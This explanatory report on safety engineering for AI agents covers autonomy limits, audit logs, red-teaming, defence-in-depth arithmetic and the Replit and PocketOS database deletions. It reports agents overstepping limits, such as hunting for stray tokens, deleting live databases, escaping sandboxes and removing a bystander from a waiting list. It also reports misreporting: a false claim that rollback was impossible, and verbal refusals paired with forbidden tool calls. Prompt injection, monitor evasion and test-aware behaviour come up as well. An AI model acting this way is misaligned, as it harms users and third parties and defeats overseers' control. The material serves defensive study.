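# Safety engineering for AI agent products: limits on autonomy, audit logs and adversarial testing

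## What an AI agent product is and what can go wrong

An AI agent uses a language model, a program that generates text, to plan and take actions through software tools over several steps towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can read files, run programs, change a database or submit an expense claim, then use the result to choose its next step. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are prominent examples, and companies also use agents for customer service and office paperwork. Safety engineering for these products means keeping an agent's actions acceptable to its users and to the other people they affect.

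### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no single agreed definition of an agent. Lists of an agent's parts differ mostly in how they divide them, and five parts cover most of what the lists include. The model plans and chooses actions. Instructions set out the agent's role and what it should avoid. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools connect the model to other systems, such as a search engine, a file store or a payment service. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and on what terms.

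The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Five Eyes countries, also lists external data sources as a separate component, which seems sensible because attackers can plant instructions in them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds the environment in which the agent runs, because an agent on a laptop inside a company network can reach different data than one on a personal phone. In May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added controls and logging to its list of core components, alongside the model and the tools.

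According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model only outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Engineers often call the program around the model the harness.

Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text that goes to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) says that OpenAI's prompt contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force, facts about the working environment and, last, the user's words. The model then generates either a message for the user or a tool call. Here it would transcribe a photograph, extract the amount and the vendor, pick a category, and generate a call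 to the company's expense system. When the harness runs that call, a claim appears in the system, which is the first change to anything outside the conversation.

The harness adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Suppose the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The model has no information about the cap, so the agent might stop and ask the user for permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy, revises its plan and continues. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call.

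Most of the safety engineering happens between the tool call and its execution. An instruction never to submit expenses without confirmation changes what the model is likely to request, but a check in the harness determines whether the request runs. Such checks may not cover every tool. Codex has a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, systems and networks an agent can reach. Bolin notes that it applies only to the tool Codex provides for running shell commands. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails.

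The loop is also why developers need a separate record. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long task Codex replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted and unreadable to a person. Codex can finish the task from this version, but it is useless to an investigator. An audit log is a record of an agent's instructions, actions, approvals and results, kept so that others can reconstruct what happened.

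### Action space and autonomy

An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space, which is the set of actions it can take. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps and acts without a person's approval. IMDA shows that the two can vary separately by comparing two versions of a software engineering agent. The first can search and read any file to diagnose a fault without asking anyone, but it cannot write to files or reach external systems. The second can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step. The first version therefore has more autonomy but a smaller action space than the second.

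*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do and where it operates. It grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator (least autonomy) to observer (most). IMDA's levels of human involvement draw on this scale. A product can also set different levels for different actions. For example, Anthropic lets users allow an agent to read their calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation.

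In IMDA's table of risk factors, the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how bad a failure would be, while its autonomy affects how likely one is. A read-only agent that works without human approval may go wrong often without breaking anything, although it can still expose private data if it can send that data elsewhere. An agent that needs approval to write to a live database may go wrong less often, but a single harmful change that the approver misses could do serious damage.

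Engineers use different tools to limit an agent's action space and its autonomy. Sandboxes shrink the action space, as does least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. An approval prompt, which requires a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it, is meant to lower autonomy. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of such prompts. Many of those commands were surely harmless, but a person who clicks "approve" by habit leaves the agent with more autonomy than its settings suggest. Anthropic's alternative is a permission classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action in the person's place.

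### Four sources of harmful action

The same article gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. One agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.
- Honest mistakes about what an action will affect. An agent might delete a resource as a test copy when other people are sharing it.
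- Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, so that it follows the attacker and not its user. An email in the user's inbox might contain an order to forward the last ten messages to an outside address.
- A misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. A hypothetical case would be an agent that switches off logging to conceal work nobody asked for.

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see the last of these in practice, though it tests every model for it. It had specific examples of overeager behaviour and honest mistakes from its own testing.

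Some real incidents are hard to classify. In one that Anthropic logged, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. That could be overreach or a simple mistake. The classification hardly matters for a safeguard that blocks actions, and Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to stop the action. But it matters a good deal for a monitor that looks for bad intentions, because an overeager agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and reads like competent problem-solving taken one step too far.

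GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a similar Australian case outside the software industry. A user asked an AI assistant for a gym booking, and the assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The user had not explicitly approved this method. The assistant also removed another customer, who had no part in the request, from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

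The list of four leaves out the user. Two months later, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* regrouped the risks under user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Misuse includes malice but also carelessness, such as asking an agent to bypass a check that the user finds annoying. An approval prompt is a poor defence against misuse because the user causing the problem is the one who answers it. Better models may not make the other risks fade. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Some of its own models had escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

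### Limits, records and tests

Developers respond to these hazards in three ways. They limit what the agent may do by restricting its tools and permissions, running it in a sandbox and adding approval prompts. They keep an audit log, which should show what it did. They also test it under adverse conditions, aiming to find failures before a customer or an attacker does. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to set explicit limits on autonomous planning and execution, log actions and outcomes, and have a means of halting the agent. OpenAI researchers argued in 2023 that such measures belong in a single programme.

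Each question is relevant to the gym booking. Login credentials that worked only on the user's own reservations would have prevented the assistant from accessing the waiting list. A log would have given the gym the name it needed to restore and evidence of whether anyone had approved the removal. Before release, a tester could have asked the assistant for a place in a full class and watched what it tried.

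Testing comes in two forms. An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a system can do or how it behaves. It uses the same tasks and scoring each time and produces a rate that developers can compare across versions. In red-teaming, also called adversarial testing, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, and they change their approach as they learn. Red-teaming primarily finds failures that nobody had anticipated.

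Anthropic used both an evaluation and red-teaming to test its permission classifier, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the evaluation, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research did the red-teaming. It spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with those attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that a safeguard lets through, fell from 12% to 7%. The red team's attacks were by then serving as an evaluation, as good attacks often do. Anthropic cautions against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

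Scoring an agent also requires checking how it did the task. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists among the lessons of an agent-testing exercise that the path an agent takes deserves as much attention as the outcome. An agent can reach a harmless result by an unsafe route, and a test that checks only the result would miss this.

### Why checking the text is not enough

Safety tests for language models were developed around chatbots, and they mostly score what the model writes. An agent's final message is only part of its output. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and the message only reports that the work is finished. Filtering that message can't undo changes the agent has already made.

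An agent's final message can also contradict its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time mock tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then asked for restricted data, in most cases with wording designed to get round a refusal. They counted a gap whenever a model attempted a forbidden tool call but its final message refused the request and disclosed no personal data. When the instructions told the models to verify authorisation before calling any tool, they still found 219 gaps in roughly 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79%). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs where it refused.

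In most of the fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model failed even if it looked at the data and then declined to pass it on. One result is still directly useful to product builders. In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before (the experiment could not have detected a difference much below ten percentage points), but less personal data reached their answers, with reductions of 6 to 31 points under neutral instructions.

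Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a different comparison on five openly downloadable models, all small or old by late 2026. They posed each harmful request once in plain chat and once with tools available. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call in the ordinary tool setting. Wording may explain part of this, because only the tool versions of the prompts named specific tools. Both studies tested models with a thin layer of software around them, so their figures are not failure rates for finished products with sandboxes and approvals.

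Command R 7B, the model with the 10% figure, called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and Gupta and colleagues scored every one of those calls as unsafe, so the 10% figure doesn't show that it chose its actions well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well in the earlier study for a similar reason, since it made no tool call in 74% of runs under neutral instructions. In runs where they did use a tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

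## Why limits, records and testing are linked: OpenAI's 2023 paper

In December 2023, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4, which could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published that month by OpenAI researchers Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed seven practices for keeping more capable agents safe and listed open questions under each. The paper also announced OpenAI grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agents' effects and on ways to make them safe.

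In their example of a failure, a user who does not live in Japan asks a shopping assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties could have prevented this. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The deployer, which built the product around the model, could have required approval for purchases. The user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer. Each can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues wanted an agreed baseline of good practice, so that after an accident people could work out who had fallen short of it. Others have since drawn up their own lists, such as the ten principles of the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

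"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" describes its seven practices together as "defense-in-depth", meaning several safeguards used so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. It also warns that the seven were not enough even for the systems of 2023. None of them covers protecting an agent from hijacking by attackers, which is a large gap because much of the later trouble has come from prompt injection.

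### The seven practices

The deployer or the user should first test whether an agent is suitable for the task. This is hard because small error rates compound. If mistakes at different steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. One early customer, building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service, split the work into information gathering, calculation and reasoning, and tested each separately. Separate tests don't show whether the agent can chain the steps together. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use, and expected even those tests to miss rare events.

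Limits on an agent's actions can be absolute or conditional. A deployer might bar an agent from controlling weapons, and require a person's approval for a large irreversible payment. It can also make the agent stop after a set time until someone reauthorises it. Approval works only if people understand what they are approving, and Shavit and colleagues worried that people facing a stream of requests would become a "rubber stamp". Anthropic's 93% acceptance rate suggests the worry was reasonable. Absolute bans can be evaded, because an agent that is allowed to send email can persuade a human to do the forbidden thing for it. Strict network controls and sandboxes would help, though Shavit and colleagues doubted that existing sandboxes could hold a highly capable agent.

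Developers can also shape an agent's default behaviour, which is what it does when its instructions don't cover a situation. Sensible defaults include assuming that users would rather not spend money, choosing the least disruptive way to reach a goal, and asking when a request is unclear. But frequent questions make a product tiresome, and answering them may require users to reveal private information. Knowing more about a user doesn't guarantee better behaviour, since some models use that knowledge to tell people what they want to hear.

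Legibility means letting the user see what the agent did and why. Shavit and colleagues recommended a ledger of the agent's actions. They also considered showing users its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but they trusted this less. Early studies had found that some models' written reasoning did not match how they reached their answers, and the reasoning was becoming too long for people to follow. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards does not solve this, because it is likely to make up an explanation.

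Automatic monitoring uses a second AI system to read records that people don't have time to read. If the monitor is the same model as the agent, the computing bill may double. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent. Keeping the records also puts users' privacy at risk. The most awkward problem is that the monitor reads the same text as the agent, so a prompt injection that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor and leave the attack unreported.

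Some harm, such as a criminal's use of an agent for fraud, is hard to prevent at the source. For these cases, the paper suggests attributability, which means giving each running agent an identifier linked to the person responsible for it. A bank, for example, could demand the identifier before accepting a payment. However, criminals would have good reason to forge identifiers, and a victim who never deals with the agent directly would have no chance to ask for one.

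Interruptibility means that the user can always stop the agent, but stopping halfway can cause problems. If an agent has sent two of five meeting invitations, for example, two people now expect a meeting that may never happen. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggested that agents prepare a fallback in advance, in this case a message to the people already invited. Fallbacks get harder to prepare as tasks get longer. If the user can't or won't stop the agent, the deployer or the data centre's operator may have to, and they would need to know roughly what is running on their machines.

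### What each part needs from the others

Shavit and colleagues discuss each practice separately, and some of the links between them are stronger than others. The clearest link is between testing and limits. They write that while tests remain immature, deployers and users may have to rely more on other practices, such as human approval for high-stakes actions. It follows that better test results could justify fewer approvals. They list how to set approval requirements according to an agent's measured reliability as an open question.

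*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes rules for how much autonomy to give AI systems that write, defend and attack software. The maximum autonomy for an action depends on how bad an error would be, whether someone can undo it, how fast the decision must be, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. Under these rules, an agent may test a program with random inputs in an isolated environment without supervision, but it needs a person's approval to attack a live system. Only people may change the rules. Ghanem leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "low" or "high" on each criterion, so two organisations could apply the same rules to the same agent and set different limits.

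Records can replace some approvals. Recording an action slows an agent down less than waiting for approval does, so records can cover many more actions, but Shavit and colleagues say that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. The gym assistant from the previous section failed that condition when it removed a customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. Ghanem develops the idea into an "action envelope", in which an accountable person defines a set of reversible actions in advance, the agent takes them at full speed, and people audit a sample later. Ghanem predicts that at high volume this will catch more errors than approving every action, because people who approve actions all day stop checking them. The prediction draws on older research into automation, and an experiment to test it directly has only been proposed.

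In their 2023 paper, Shavit and colleagues barely discuss turning logged failures into new tests, which many engineers would consider the main reason to keep logs. They say only that seeing an agent's reasoning allows for "subsequent debugging".

OpenAI's 2023 paper covers testing the safeguards themselves in more detail, though nearly all of it as questions. These include how a deployer can check that an agent obeys its constraints, how to test a sandbox without risking a real escape, and how to verify that a monitor catches mistakes. Ghanem suggests practical measures, such as planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find, or timing how long it takes to halt the system in a drill. If a reviewer never overrules a machine with a known error rate, the reviewer is not properly checking its output.

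### The arithmetic of defence in depth

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions and two safeguards each miss 10% of them. If their failures are independent, the second safeguard misses 10% of the 100 actions that got past the first, so 10 get through, or 1% of the total. If both safeguards miss the same 100 actions, all 100 get through, as many as with one safeguard.

Partial overlap gives a result in between, and it can arise even when the safeguards have no connection with each other. Let m₁ and m₂ be the chances that each safeguard misses a particular action. If chance alone decides the two outcomes for that action, then across all dangerous actions:

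P(both miss) = average(m₁) × average(m₂) + covariance(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is positive when the actions that are hard for one safeguard are also hard for the other. Ghanem applies this formula to a program's author and its tester, following Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 actions are well disguised, and each safeguard misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each still misses 100 actions in total. Both miss about 30 of the disguised actions and 2 of the others, so the joint miss rate is a little over 3%, about three times the rate for independent failures.

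The assumption that layers fail independently matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten techniques which each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated. They conclude that a weaker technique with unusual failure modes is often worth more research effort than a stronger one that fails alongside the rest. They study methods of aligning models and set aside monitoring and evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies to agent products.

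Defence in depth does not apply equally to all seven practices. The miss rates multiply only for safeguards that can each stop an action on their own, such as a sandbox, a permission classifier or an attentive human approver. A log cannot stop an action in progress, and a pre-release test ends before the agent starts work. Strictly, then, defence in depth is an argument for having several limits. Tests and records are needed to find out where between 1% and 10% the joint miss rate lies. A company that tests its classifier with one set of attacks and its sandbox with another will learn the miss rate of each, but not how often both miss the same attack. To measure that, it needs to run the same attacks against both and record which safeguard stopped which attack.

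### Safety as a property of the whole system

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by having 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without talking to each other, then running every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict (recounted in Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). A few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

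Leveson became a leading figure in system safety, the study of how accidents happen in aircraft, power plants and other complex systems, many of which are partly run by software. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. The central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who operate it and the organisation around them, so a system can hurt someone even when every component is reliable.

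Dobbe's examples include the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Most press coverage focused on the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board also named the driver's conduct the probable cause, but it faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day is in much the same position as that driver.

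In Leveson's account, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe the state of that process, and an accurate model of how the process behaves. This fits agent products fairly well. Permissions express the constraints, and an off switch is one way to act. Logs let people observe the agent, and developers use tests to find out whether they have understood it. More of one does not make up for the absence of another, so even a perfect log is little help to someone who can't stop the agent.

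System safety also addresses how findings should feed back into a system's design, which the 2023 paper barely addresses. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. Dobbe wants engineers to use audits, accident investigations and staff reports to correct that drift. The findings should change the constraints and people's understanding of the system, as well as the part that failed.

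The tradition gives less support to adding more safeguards. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) ranks redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety, because it adds complexity and encourages risk-taking. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. Removing a hazard works better, which for an agent would mean withdrawing its permission to delete a live database before adding another monitor for deletions.

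The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, concluding from cases like Fermi that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads fast. He argued that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues reply that redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered, and that designers can often make a system simpler and its parts less dependent on each other.

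Some historical evidence supports whole-system programmes. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the US nuclear Navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average before 1963, then began a "wildly successful" safety programme called SUBSAFE. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes in the Navy. Submarines also stay in service for decades, whereas a company may replace the model inside its agent several times a year, and each replacement makes some earlier test results out of date.

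### Whether testers can stay independent

If a company runs limits, records and tests as a single programme, its testers may end up answering to the people whose work they test. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. An in-house team will struggle to have all three. Dobbe warns that auditors who lack independence may lose their objectivity, and that people change their behaviour when they expect an audit. Testers can also go easy without being ordered to. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a construction deadline for the space station. Dulac and colleagues argue that the screensavers showed staff which goal came first, whatever managers said about safety.

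Limits, logs and testing can be linked without putting them under one manager. Testers need access to the logs and a description of the limits, but they can have both without reporting to the product team. Shavit and colleagues divide the work among developers, deployers and users, and their paper doesn't require one company to do it all. Apollo Research, for example, attacked Anthropic's permission classifier and gave Anthropic the attacks that worked, which linked testing and limits across two companies.

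Sharing information also has a drawback, because a red team that starts from the developer's logs will tend to look for the kinds of failure already recorded there. Ghanem cites research in which people relied less on a machine's answer if they had to form a judgement before seeing it. The same precaution would suit red teams, who could attack before reading the list of known weaknesses.

### When safeguards share a model

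Having separate managers helps little if everyone uses the same model. Ghanem points out that two companies could be fully independent under IEEE 1012 and still license the same model, with the same blind spots. Shavit and colleagues had already warned of "algorithmic monoculture", in which systems with similar training fail in similar ways at the same time, and asked how to verify a monitor whose training resembles the agent's.

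Ron and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the 1986 experiment with coding agents instead of students. They collected 48 versions that passed a screening test and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, taking a majority vote among groups of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

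Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the share dropped below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Both experiments concern programs that solve the same problem, so the percentages don't transfer to an agent and its monitor. Using a different model for the monitor probably still helps, but much less than simple multiplication implies.

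Safeguards that do not use a language model are a better remedy. A file permission that blocks deletion works the same way however persuasive the injected text is. Ghanem prefers such safeguards wherever they exist but concedes that they cover only what their designers specified. The file permission would not stop an agent from making a permitted edit to the wrong file.

For checks that rely on a model, Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap. Suppose a monitor misses 30% of the agent's own harmful actions but only 10% of harmful actions that testers planted independently. The ratio is 3, where 1 would indicate independence, and the company should measure it again whenever it changes either model. The proposal comes from a conceptual paper with no experiment of its own, and it is difficult to apply because somebody has to find the harmful actions the monitor missed without relying on the monitor.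 That requires detailed records of what the agent did and a set of planted failures, so the danger of shared blind spots is a reason to connect records with testing.

### Autonomy that nobody should have granted

A company could have independent testers and varied safeguards and still give an agent power it should not have. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risk to people rises with the control they hand over. They rank systems on five levels. At the lowest, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At the highest, it writes and runs new code, and there they find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They doubt that guardrails are enough, because people set them in advance and an agent that writes its own code can act in ways the guardrails do not cover. They cite a 1980 incident in which American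 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error only by cross-checking other warning systems.

The line they draw at full autonomy is hard to apply to current products. Their table classes any system that writes and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would rule out Claude Code and Codex. But their text defines full autonomy as running such code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent in a sandbox has such constraints. On this narrower reading, they are arguing for firm limits. They also ask for reliable overrides and for new methods of verifying that agents stay within bounds, both of which involve testing.

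Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes capping the number of actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement, mainly out of concern about human extinction. An agent could take 100 such actions only after enough evidence had accumulated that all sequences of 99 carry very low risk. The proposal responds to weaknesses in testing, since some dangers are too great to test in the real world and an agent that recognises a test may behave well only until it ends. But developers would have to send regulators a description of the agent's action space, its autonomy limit and evidence that shorter sequences had been safe. The cap therefore still depends on records and tests, and an agent that behaves well only under test could qualify for a higher limit.

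Limiting the number of actions also doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do in one step. Osogami would exclude inherently dangerous actions from the action space, but accepts that the safety of most actions depends on context. Deleting a test database is routine, but deleting one that customers are using may be ruinous, and a limit of 100 steps, or even ten, would allow either.

The objection is strongest for harm that nobody can reverse, because reviewing the log comes too late and testing can't easily rule out rare failures. To be 95% confident that an action goes wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure, under conditions that match real use. If the action would destroy data that nobody can restore, withdrawing the permission is easier than running those tests and more certain to work.

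## Production databases deleted by coding agents

Permission to delete a live database is an obvious candidate to withhold from every agent. Coding agents deleted live databases at one company in July 2025 and at another in April 2026, although both companies had written rules meant to prevent destructive changes. Both recovered their data, though each at first had reason to think it was gone.

### Replit, July 2025

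Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent 100 hours using Replit to build "a commercial grade app", as quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. According to SaaStr, the app's production database, which its live service used, held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

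Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody alters the software. He had told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission and, as SFist (2025) reports, to show him every proposed change first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran some database queries that came back empty, then ran commands that wiped the data.

The agent could delete the production database because Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use. SaaStr accepts some blame for never suspecting that the two shared a database. Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a measure meant to prevent changes to live systems, but it existed only as a request in the chat. SaaStr says that enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible" on Replit.

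Lemkin then asked the agent what had happened. It said it had run unauthorised commands and wrongly told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Replit already saved code and data together as checkpoints, according to its database supplier, Neon, and The Stack found the rollback feature described in Replit's quick-start guide. Lemkin recovered the data himself. He said the agent had lied, but SaaStr also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made up a plausible answer. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged it.

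Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Within 72 hours Masad announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. SaaStr thought separating the databases would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that planning mode was a real freeze. According to Replit's later documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

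### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software that customers don't use.

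The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one deletion request, which erased the production database in nine seconds. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a similar search for tokens by one of its own agents.

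When asked to explain the deletion, the agent listed the rules it said it had broken. One was "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" Another prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane says these match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's project rules. The git rule didn't strictly cover the deletion, because git tracks versions of code and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API. The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it made an honest mistake as well as an overeager one, but its explanation is weak evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns and may apologise to please the user.

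Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so Crane believed that the most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored the old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway did have a newer copy. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The outage had lasted more than 30 hours, so most of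 that time went on finding out that a recent copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it.

### Instructions and permissions

A rule in an agent's instructions is part of the text the model reads before generating its next step, and it only makes a forbidden step less likely. If a model obeyed such a rule in 99.99% of sessions, in a tool that runs 100,000 sessions a day the rule would still be broken in about ten sessions a day, and the person who wrote it could not predict which ones.

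The database or cloud provider checks a credential's permissions when the agent sends a deletion request. If the credential doesn't allow deletion, the request fails, whatever is in the model's context or output. With Replit's read-only copy, for example, the agent can still generate a delete command, but the command has no effect on the live data. Cartagena and Teixeira saw the same pattern when they blocked forbidden tool calls.

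Crane reached this conclusion too, writing that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. But PocketOS also had an enforced limit, Railway's token check. Railway found the token valid and carried out the request as designed. The token allowed far more than its purpose required. Software that enforces a limit can also have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which Cursor's agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent read-only until the user approves its plan.

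Some rules cannot be turned into permissions, because a database cannot check, for example, whether an agent is guessing. Written instructions are still useful for matters of judgement, such as when to stop and ask, but "don't delete the live database" is simple enough to enforce through permissions.

### What each safeguard would have changed

The table applies six safeguards to the PocketOS deletion.

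| Safeguard | Likely effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower credential | Prevented it | The token cannot delete volumes, or cannot reach the live environment |
| Separate test and live databases | Prevented it | No credential the agent can find works on the live one |
| Approval step | Prevented it, if the approver was paying attention | A person sees the request and recognises the volume as live |
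| Backups held elsewhere | Shortened the outage | PocketOS knows about the backup and can restore it |
| Better log | Only explained it | The log records commands, files read and approval settings |
| Prior adversarial test | Prevented it, if someone acted on the result | The test includes a stray token and direct access to Railway's API |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower credential was available. Crane says that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live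 service, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume.

PocketOS already had a staging environment, and the agent was working in it. The separation failed because the agent could read a file containing a token that worked everywhere. According to the October 2025 version of Cursor's security page, reading files needs no approval, although users can block particular files. In practice, an agent can do whatever is allowed by any password or token it can find.

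An approval step would have to require a response from a person. Crane suggests making users type the volume's name before a deletion, but an agent could type it too. His other suggestion, confirmation by text message or email, is better, provided the agent can't read the messages. Having a person monitor the agent is not enough either. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could not stop the deletion, which took nine seconds. An automatic permission classifier could have acted in time, but it would have needed some way to tell that the volume was live.

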